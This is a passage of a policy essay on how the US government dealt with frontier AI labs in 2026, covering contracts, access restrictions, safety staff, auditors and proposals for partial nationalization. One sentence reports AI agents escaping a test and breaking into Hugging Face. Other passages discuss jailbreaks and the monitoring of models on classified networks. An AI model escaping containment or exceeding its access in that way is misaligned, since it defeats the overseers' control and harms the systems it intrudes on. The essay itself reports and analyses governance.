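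The NSA's reported use seems inconsistent with the Defense Department's position, but there are possible legal explanations. The designation that Lin could not suspend might not have covered access without a purchase. The NSA could also have relied on the department's six-month phase-out, though it would be odd to start using a new model from a supplier that was being phased out.

In May, while the administration was working out how to adopt Mythos, the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Lin later cited the Mythos talks as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

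The government could have defended this better than it did. An engineer does not need to trust Anthropic to check whether a flaw Mythos finds in a program is real and whether the repair works. A commander who uses a model to assess a target in a hurry has much less chance to check the answer. The government could therefore consistently accept a distrusted company's model for the first job and reject it for the second. This defense would not cover letting Mythos operate freely inside the NSA's secret systems, where a subverted model could do serious damage.

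The NSA's purpose also affects whether its access counts as safety work. The agency protects national-security systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws would be useful for both. The project was for defense, but the reports of NSA use do not establish that the agency used the model only for that purpose. Anthropic's terms for national-security customers had already allowed offensive cyber operations.

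In the nuclear work, NNSA gave Anthropic knowledge that the company lacked, but with Mythos most of the help went from Anthropic to the government, in the form of a warning, access and resources. The government may have contributed something in return, such as advice on which systems most needed protection, but the court's account describes no such contribution. Officials heard about the model early, but that did not in itself let them stop its release, and the account describes no government test that Mythos had to pass first.

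### The secret measures of summer 2026

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on August 5 that the administration and several companies were developing secret safety measures together. Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc," and the big technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed description of how a lab contains a model that can break into computer networks would help an attacker, or a later model trained on the text, find the weak points. But officials can protect such details and still publish the names of the companies, the general aims and the person responsible for checking the results. They can also brief members of Congress in private. If officials do none of this, the public has to trust that the measures are worthwhile.

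The government's buying power could improve safety, because companies that want federal contracts have a reason to accept burdensome precautions they would otherwise resist. But they also have a reason to offer whatever officials find reassuring, even if it does little to improve safety. Some of the summer's ideas may have ended up in the public accord that followed in September, but it is not clear which ones, if any.

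### The accord of September 29

On September 29, President Trump hosted the heads of the big AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI of every kind. Anthropic signed four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit.

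The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They also include protections against models unintentionally getting into computer systems, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump's board could become the most important part of the plan if it can demand documents or see unreleased models, but it would add much less if it only receives reports from the companies.

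All of this is voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States is keeping self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

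"Voluntary" needs some qualification when the other party is the US government. No law punishes a company for refusing to sign, but the six companies had all seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused a different request. They also wanted things from the administration, such as contracts and support for building data centers. But the terms seem mild enough that most of the companies might have signed without any pressure, so their signatures are weak evidence of coercion.

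### Auditors by December 31

The accord became more specific on December 3, when the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

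The companies are therefore supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This order may make practical sense, since an auditor needs time to learn how a lab works and could help write sensible standards. But a company that chooses its auditor first may choose one that shares its view of what the standards should be.

The deadlines let the public check whether the companies have acted. In January a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor and the head of its safety team, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge. A company could keep its promise to hire an outside auditor by hiring one who tests unreleased models, interviews staff in private and publishes the findings, or one who only reads the company's policies and confirms that they exist.

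Financial audits have a similar weakness, because a company pays the firm that examines its accounts. US law partly makes up for this with accounting standards, a public regulator for auditors, and penalties for false statements to investors. The accord so far has no equivalent safeguards for AI safety. A company that missed the December deadline would be embarrassed and might have worse relations with the federal government, but it would not automatically be fined.

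### How a purchasing dispute can interrupt safety work

| Work | What the government added | What the public can check | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear screening | Secret expertise, and a list of indicators it could share | The method and scores, but not the list or prompts | NNSA can end the testing, but Anthropic's classifier would keep running |
| Mythos | No specific contribution on record | A few dates and Anthropic's sworn account; unnamed sources for NSA use | A decision by either side |
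| Summer 2026 measures | Unknown | Little beyond their existence | Unknown |
| White House accord | Political pressure and deadlines | Whether the companies name auditors and safety teams on time | A company or the president losing interest |

The government's contribution was most valuable in nuclear screening, but that work was vulnerable to a dispute over Anthropic's two usage restrictions, which had nothing to do with whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Claude would still need testing even if the government never bought it again, because millions of other people could still use it. By contrast, Mythos apparently gained government users while the dispute was still in court, presumably because officials wanted to use the model themselves.

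Congress could protect the nuclear testing by funding it separately from the purchase of AI models and offering it to every frontier lab. NNSA would then have a reason to test a company's models even while another department refused to do business with that company. This would give the government more access to the labs, but for a narrow purpose stated publicly in the law.

Joint work may also protect safeguards. In its April note on the Anthropic case, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised AI companies that sell to the government to avoid "unapproved technical guardrails." A lab that followed this advice would be more comfortable with a nuclear filter that federal experts had helped design than with a filter against mass surveillance that it had designed alone. Nuclear filters are valuable, but officials are much less likely to help build safeguards that restrict the government's own conduct.

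## What happened to safety staff

Federal experts can help design a nuclear filter, but a lab's employees have to test it, study its failures and repair it. They would also have to notice if a model on a military network began making dangerous mistakes. Much less is public about these employees than about the contracts. Most of the evidence comes from one promise by OpenAI, Anthropic's court filings, and employees who protested or lost their jobs. Many of those who protested or lost their jobs did not work on safety.

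### What a safety researcher needs

Suppose intelligence analysts use a model to summarize intercepted messages, and it sometimes drops the word "not" when translating one dialect. If the same error occurred on a commercial service, a safety researcher who heard about it could read the prompts and answers, find which phrases cause it, and look for similar errors elsewhere. The researcher could then discuss it with colleagues, help retrain the model, and publish a warning.

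On a classified network, the researcher needs permission for almost all of this. To read the messages, the researcher needs a security clearance at the right level and a reason that the government accepts. Some secrets are also kept in compartments, which are separately controlled groups of information about, for example, one source or one program. A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give access to them. A researcher with access to one compartment might see three of the errors and never learn about thirty others in other compartments.

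Incident reports are a separate problem because the department writes and keeps them. If military investigators concluded that a model had contributed to a failed operation, the lab would not know unless someone told it. In June, Anthropic's chief executive still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the February strike on the school in Minab.

Secrecy probably does the most damage to discussion. A cleared researcher can't describe a secret prompt to an uncleared colleague, even if that colleague trained the model, and doing so could be a crime. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, write in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people in their field "rely on close collaboration with outside experts."

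OpenAI's biggest incident of 2026 shows how much access such collaboration can require. In July its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. If a similar incident happened on a classified network, METR's investigators would need clearances, and the government would decide how much of their report the public could read.

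The nuclear project suggests a partial solution. Officials there wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with uncleared engineers. The Defense Department could likewise write artificial messages that trigger the same translation mistake for the lab to work on. This approach would be much less reliable for detecting misuse, because the officials choosing what to share might be the ones misusing the model.

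### Who can see or stop anything

Secrecy could shut a lab's safety staff out of a military deployment. If they are included, they could only be able to advise, or they could have the authority to stop a use they think is dangerous.

OpenAI promised in a February 28 post that "cleared safety and alignment researchers" would be "in the loop" and would help improve the systems over time. It didn't specify how many there would be, what they would be allowed to read, or whether any of them could stop a particular use of the systems. "In the loop" could describe someone who reviews suspicious prompts every day or someone who receives a summary once a month. The post described a plan, so it isn't evidence that any of these researchers have started this work.

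The answers to these questions might be in the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract, but The Intercept received that section with all the text blacked out. The engineers OpenAI is placing with military commands don't provide that oversight, since their job under the contract is to help staff use the system.

OpenAI says it has full discretion over its technical safeguards and could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. But executives would presumably decide whether to terminate it. A researcher who found a violation would first have to tell them about it, which could be difficult if the evidence was in a compartment the executives couldn't access. The published evidence therefore shows that OpenAI promised its safety researchers would be present, but doesn't establish that they have any authority of their own.

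In March OpenAI also said that the department planned a working group of leaders from the labs, the cloud companies and the department's own policy and operational offices. Such a group could be useful for raising general worries, such as those about models that analyze purchased data. It is less suited to stopping a particular use, and its members may not be the researchers who see the problems.

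At the end of July, OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Senior staff in other teams took over subjects such as biology and cyber, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The new arrangement may work just as well, and it is not evidence about the classified deployment.

Anthropic's safety staff had most of their influence before the company delivered Claude Gov. Anthropic decided how to train the model and whether to supply it, so its safety researchers could test it and push for changes. Anthropic says that after delivery they could not see how Claude was being used, and that even engineers with security clearances would have only the access the department gave them. This is the best-documented case of a lab's safety staff being shut out of a deployed system.

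Google's contract seems to limit what safety staff can do. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, who reads the reported terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful government use. If he is right, an engineer who maintains a Gemini filter could object to loosening it, but Google would have little room to support them. Bullock did not see the same duty in the public parts of OpenAI's contract, but cautioned that the rest might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

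That is evidence of limited authority at Google, but it doesn't show whether any of its safety researchers are cleared to see how the military uses Gemini. The public terms for xAI are too sparse to support any of the three descriptions.

### Staff support for Anthropic

Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic soon after its break with the Pentagon. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 10 that nearly 900 of them had signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. These were essentially the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

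A smaller group filed a court brief within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits on March 9. It had 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They signed in a personal capacity and described themselves as engineers, researchers, scientists and other professionals, so the brief was not specifically a protest by safety staff. They argued that punishing Anthropic would hurt American competitiveness in AI. Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit on March 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

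Judge Lin cited the employees' warning when she ruled for Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company despite the employees' brief. Both cases were about the supply chain risk designation, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have changed OpenAI's or Google's contract.

In the best-known resignation, Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI in early March over the Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." In a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI said she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division and was not a researcher, correcting the many headlines that called her its head of robotics. She was therefore a senior employee but not a member of the safety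 staff.

She also objected mainly to how OpenAI handled the deal, not to military work in general. In a message quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*, she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost," because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails. Altman had by then called the deal rushed and sloppy, which conceded much of her point.

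OpenAI's contract, revised in March, is the one that staff most plausibly helped to change. Nolan describes dissent inside the company, customers boycotting ChatGPT, and a backlash so wide that Altman apologized and reopened the terms. Employees probably contributed, but their influence can't be separated from that of the customers. Kalinowski's resignation can't have been the cause, because she announced it several days after OpenAI published the new language on March 2. The revision dealt only with surveillance and did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, the other subject of the open letter.

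### Protests at Google

On April 27, before Google signed its deal, more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They included over 20 directors and vice presidents. A Google DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that the number of employees had reached about a thousand.

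The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports the letter's argument that Google could not monitor its AI on a network cut off from the outside world, which would leave "trust us" as the only guardrail. The argument is sound, since Anthropic had lost the ability to monitor Claude in exactly this way. Google could have answered it by asking for reviewers with security clearances or its own monitoring filter.

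The Information reported the deal the next day. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it. He called the outcome "shameful" because Google could not veto uses, had agreed to modify its filters at the government's request, and had settled for "aspirational language." His complaint about the filters is the most relevant to safety staff because Google would be modifying their work.

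Google did not back down and told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because the company had never clearly announced it internally. If so, those employees could not have offered to test the deployment.

In 2018, employee protests led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. Laura Nolan, one of those who resigned, told Fortune that layoffs have since weakened tech workers' position, and that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protests.

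The product has changed too. Maven needed engineers to keep building a system for the military, so they could delay it by refusing. The department now wants Gemini, which Google develops for everyone, and a few hundred people refusing military work would hardly delay it. Google can also argue that its competitors have signed similar terms and that refusing could bring legal and business risks. The government's treatment of Anthropic made that argument much more convincing, which weakened the protesters' position without the government having to discipline anyone at Google.

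In May, DeepMind employees in the UK tried to form a union to gain more leverage. The Communication Workers Union held a vote among its members at DeepMind and said 98% backed the bid. This is weak evidence of opinion across the office, because other employees did not vote and the union did not say how many members took part. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that recognition would cover about 1,000 staff.

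The workers wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also asked Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individual employees refuse projects on moral grounds. The right to refuse would protect a safety engineer who did not want to remove a filter, but Google could give the task to someone else. The campaign also planned "research strikes," in which employees would stop improving products such as Gemini. These could be more effective than refusing military projects, because they would affect the model that the Defense Department and all of Google's other customers use.

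Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported on May 20 that Google had declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but had agreed to talks through a public mediation body. A spokesperson said the request was to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. Recognition on those terms would not by itself give employees a say over a Pentagon contract.

Google's staff may have influenced the wording the company accepted, since Turner and others objected during the negotiations. But there is no sign that their protests changed the agreement after Google signed it.

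### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) appeared on October 2, a week before the company's public statement. The dispute concerns sensitive information and contact with outsiders. Neither the researchers' letter nor the Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) mentions defense or classified work. "Sensitive" is broader than "classified," and companies commonly use it for their own secrets.

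OpenAI said on October 9 that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust," after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not explain what each person had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

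Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information for a news story about new models that would be harder to monitor, and say the story damaged their own work.

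These accounts are detailed, but they come from people defending their reputations, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. Wang's would be the easiest to check, because the company should have a record of her requests to IT. Korbak's case may depend on what the rules were at the time. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was developing its policies for the METR investigation "in real time," so he could have acted in good faith and still shared more than management wanted. If so, the policies were probably not as "clear" as OpenAI says.

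The three worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak and colleagues also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The request is reasonable whichever account of the firings is right. The internal safety teams that six companies have promised the White House by December 31 will need similar rules. Researchers with security clearances would need them most, because they must follow the government's secrecy rules as well as their employer's and could be prosecuted, not just fired, if they misjudge what is allowed.

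## Do the arrangements amount to partial nationalization?

The US government has gained some of an owner's powers over the frontier labs, mostly over Anthropic and OpenAI. For each lab, the table gives answers to the six questions that distinguish an owner from an ordinary customer.

| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | No known government stake | No known government stake | No known government stake, but OpenAI proposed one of 5% | No known government stake |
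| Who decides what it builds? | Anthropic; officials threatened compulsion but did not use it | Google, though it must help change filters on request | OpenAI; its contract covers special "mission models" on redacted terms | xAI, as far as outsiders know |
| Who gets access? | In June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw two models | Google decides, as far as outsiders know | In June 2026 officials approved the first users of a new model | xAI decides, as far as outsiders know |
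| Who can forbid a use? | Anthropic did, and lost its defense work | Google has two stated limits but no veto | OpenAI has some contractual limits and says it controls its safeguards | No known limits |
| Who employs the key people? | Anthropic, though the June order barred its foreign staff from two models | Google | OpenAI, which places some engineers with the military | xAI, which offers engineers with clearances |
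| Who sets the safety rules? | Mostly Anthropic; its White House commitments are voluntary | Mostly Google, likewise | Mostly OpenAI, likewise | Mostly xAI, likewise |

The defense contracts mainly changed who can forbid particular uses of the labs' models. The strongest evidence of partial nationalization comes from what the Commerce Department and the White House did about access to new models.

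### Who may use a new model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after the company launched them. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

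Officials gave a security reason. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, said Amodei had refused a request to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model," according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. If this one gave users serious help with hacking, officials were right to worry, but a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those of other public models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

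On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, OpenAI released its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 government-approved customers. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI shared the customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it did not want the process to become the "long-term default."

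The administration had lifted OpenAI's limits by July 8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official denied giving the company clearance, saying it had never needed any. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products and had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

Drug regulators also decide when customers can have a product, but a company seeking approval knows what evidence it must supply and can challenge a refusal. Critics of the June restrictions told Roytburg and Nolan that the labs had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at Wharton's AI research lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime." Officials who decide case by case can more easily favor one company or ask for something unrelated in return.

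The Commerce Department's order also briefly determined which Anthropic employees could use the company's best models. This is the closest any official has publicly come to controlling a frontier lab's workforce, although the government did not hire, fire or vet anyone.

### Shares in the labs

No public record shows a government stake in any of the four labs, but politicians and one of the labs have proposed several. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sanders's proposal is much closer than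 the others to nationalization in the strict sense, because half the votes could give the state control of a company's board.

OpenAI had been privately promoting a government stake before Sanders announced his bill. In early July the Financial Times reported that the company might give the government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said OpenAI wanted other labs to give up similar stakes. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

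In a late-September interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A 5% stake would give the government few votes but would create a conflict of interest. Axios noted that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. If the public fund had owned OpenAI shares in June, delaying Sol could have cost it money, and delaying a competitor's model could have earned it some. Equal stakes in every lab would remove the financial reason to favor OpenAI, but the fund would still lose money if officials restricted a dangerous model.

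The terms of a stake can matter more than its size. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already holds interests in about 20 private companies. Some are "golden shares," which let the holder veto certain decisions. A golden share that covered model releases would give the government more control than 5% of OpenAI's ordinary stock.

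The government acquired its Intel shares under a law that subsidizes chip factories, and Axios reports that a similar deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act might offer another way to take equity in the labs. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House bill to renew the act would limit its use for equity investments, so lawmakers seem to expect presidents to use it that way.

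OpenAI's offer of 5% of the company is weak evidence that the state is taking control, since OpenAI made it willingly. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favor with the administration. If so, it suggests OpenAI thought official goodwill might be worth that large a stake.

### An owner's powers by contract and threat

The events of 2026 support much of the Cairo Review's argument that soft nationalization is already underway. The government threatened and punished Anthropic in ways no other customer could, and its June restrictions applied to the labs' private sales, none of which required it to own shares in the labs.

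Some people in the industry expect the government to go much further. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized." But he was warning them that layoffs blamed on AI were angering the public, so his remark is a political forecast, not evidence of what officials have done.

The best objection to calling the arrangements partial nationalization is that officials have mostly stopped or delayed what labs planned to do. An owner can tell a lab's researchers what to work on, move its computing power to a new project and replace its chief executive. There is no public evidence that the government has done any of these things. Companies also remain private when regulators or courts stop them from selling products.

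The government also did not act with one purpose, as a single owner usually would. In April, its lawyers were defending Anthropic's exclusion while the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos. In late September, Trump had dinner with Amodei two days after the government defeated Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Different officials wanted different things from the company, and they did not use their powers as part of a shared plan to run it.

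### Ordinary procurement

The Defense Department's defenders describe a simpler relationship, in which the buyer sets terms that the seller may decline. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, holds roughly this view. xAI's agreement fits it best, because the company accepted "all lawful use" before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Google signed two months after the ultimatum, when the consequences of refusing were already clear, so its consent is weaker evidence that sellers are free to decline.

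Some terms that could be read as a bid for government control also reflect how the Defense Department has long bought military equipment. In August 2025 the department published a guide to the intellectual property rights it should seek in AI systems. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* analyzes the guide. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade a system, in some cases without the original contractor. That would be a large concession from a lab that guards its model weights, but the policy grew out of experience with ordinary weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights for several systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, which limited how they could maintain them.

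Federal contracts also give the government unusual power even when it makes no threats. The standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending, a requirement that Trope says commercial contracts seldom include. If a lab bound by this clause discovered what it thought was illegal surveillance, it might have to keep supplying the model until the dispute was resolved. The prototype agreements are exempt from most purchasing rules, so they may not contain the clause.

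The department's demand is easier to explain as procurement than its punishment of Anthropic is. *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, said that ending the contract would be "disappointing but not outrageous," but objected to the threats of compulsion and a supply chain risk designation. Brianna Rosen, a technology policy researcher at Oxford, points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the department could also have reopened the work to competition.

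In 1991 the department canceled the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy, and declared General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas in default, accusing them of failing to deliver what they had promised. According to Trope, the department usually continues to consider a company's bids favorably after such a termination. By contrast, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency, even though the company had delivered a model that Hegseth praised.

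### The military's dependence on companies

Toh and Mullins see power moving mainly from the government to companies. They argue that the government has outsourced military technology since the late 1970s and has lost much of its ability to build, maintain and even buy it well. They say the military largely rents commercial AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and data that guide decisions about war. Khlaaf likewise complains that AI companies are taking over the state's decisions.

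The government depends on the labs for their models. The labs still control the training of every new version, and replacing Claude took about seven months. Data may create a more lasting dependence. Palantir's Maven Smart System would be much harder to replace than Claude because it holds information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn that information into targeting recommendations.

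The weakness of this reading is that dependence can lead a government to seek control. Hegseth would have had little reason to fight over the terms for Claude if the military could easily do without it. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise treated the department's need for new versions of Claude as a reason to let the department exclude Anthropic. So the military could depend more on AI companies as a group while gaining more power over each of them, especially once it has several suppliers.

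Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its expertise and its control of important AI infrastructure, starting with data. This would move some of the military's AI into public hands while leaving the labs private. It might also reduce the pressure on the labs, because a department that could run and check its own systems would have less reason to demand control over a supplier's.

### Control over use but not development

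Officials might want to decide how the government uses AI without wanting to run the companies that make it. Hegseth's January memorandum was mainly about usage policies and how quickly the military could adopt new models. Trump told TIME that he opposed AI regulation because it could put companies out of business. The administration rescinded Biden's reporting rules on its first day, and its September accord with the labs was voluntary. A government planning to direct AI research would probably have kept the reporting rules, through which it learned what the labs were training.

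But the June restrictions applied to the labs' private customers, not to the government's own use of AI. Use and development can also overlap. When Google helps change a filter, it alters a safeguard to suit one customer's use. OpenAI says the Defense Department proposed a contract requiring "minimal refusal rates," which would have affected how the company trained its models.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, ask whether the government objects to safety guardrails themselves or to a company's independent control over them. OpenAI's deal suggests the Pentagon can tolerate guardrails, but the redacted terms leave it unclear how much independent control OpenAI kept.

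A co-author of *Soft Nationalization* made the narrower prediction that the government would mainly want control over cybersecurity, weapons and what reaches China, and this forecast fits events better. The Pentagon dispute was partly about weapons, and the June restrictions were about hacking and foreign access. Under this forecast, officials might interfere with development when they think a model threatens one of those interests, but they would not manage the labs generally.

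### What compulsion could force a lab to do

Hegseth threatened in February to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, but the government excluded the company instead. Lawyers disagree about which is harsher. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, call the exclusion a "step back" from compulsion, while Endrias and Rozenshtein call it "something more dramatic." Exclusion probably threatened more of Anthropic's revenue, but compulsion would have been closer to nationalization because it would have overruled the company's choice of what to sell.

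The legal limits depend on what the government orders. Agencies regularly use priority orders, so if these alone counted as nationalization, much of American industry would count as nationalized.

An order to supply Claude without the two usage restrictions would be harder to defend. One regulation under the Act, which Rozenshtein mentions as relevant to the dispute, lets a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale." Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, since it has never supplied a model without one. But the regulation also allows the Commerce Department to direct otherwise, so this defense depends on the restraint of the same administration that would be giving the order.

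An order to retrain Claude would raise the question of whether the Act can force a company to make something new. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to clearly grant that power, which it did not do.

Lee and colleagues argue that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a "fundamentally different system." The government could respond that Anthropic had already supplied Claude Gov, a version it trained to refuse less, and that a further reduction in refusals would be an adjustment to an existing product line. That argument would be plausible for the handling of secret documents but much weaker for an order to remove every safeguard.

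Lee and colleagues also say Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic redesign its model's safety features. The court record supports a narrower description, because he demanded only the removal of contract terms, which required no retraining.

The Constitution may also limit compulsion. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that he had no authority to do so. The justices gave weight to Congress's decision not to authorize such seizures. The Defense Production Act does authorize some compulsion, so an order that stayed within it would be easier to defend in court than Truman's. An order to take over a lab would be much more like his, because Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953.

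Even a lawful order could not guarantee good work. A court can check whether a steel company delivered 1,000 tons of plate, but it would struggle to tell whether engineers had done their best to retrain a model, or why the new version had become worse at translation. The Act binds companies, but individual researchers could resign. Its provision for bringing industry executives into government service relies on volunteers. Officials would need a good deal of cooperation if they wanted a lab's continuing skill and not just a copy of its current model.

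### Safety authority at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has long used a much deeper form of state control that still relies on private employers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, is government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site, the equipment and the weapons, while a contractor employs the scientists and manages the work. The University of California was the sole contractor from 1943 to 2006.

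The Energy Department now sets nuclear safety rules for these laboratories and can fine their contractors or reduce their fees. The contractors manage daily safety and can stop dangerous work. In 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused operations in its main plutonium building because of weaknesses in the precautions against an accidental chain reaction. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to inspect the weapons sites and make public recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject.

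The laboratories' experts have a protected way to report doubts about the weapons. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable. The law requires the secretaries of energy and defense to pass these assessments to the president unchanged, though they may add comments.

Anthropic could neither monitor nor pause Claude Gov on a classified network, and no law required anyone to pass the company's warnings to the president. Private ownership therefore gave Anthropic's staff a weaker role in safety after delivery than public ownership gives the staff of Los Alamos.

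However, the nuclear history does not make a good case for state control. The independent board was created 45 years after Los Alamos opened, and secrecy had hidden serious failures at other weapons sites. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plutonium plant near Denver, and its private operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Rules have to establish the authority to stop work and report concerns, and outside inspectors have to protect it.

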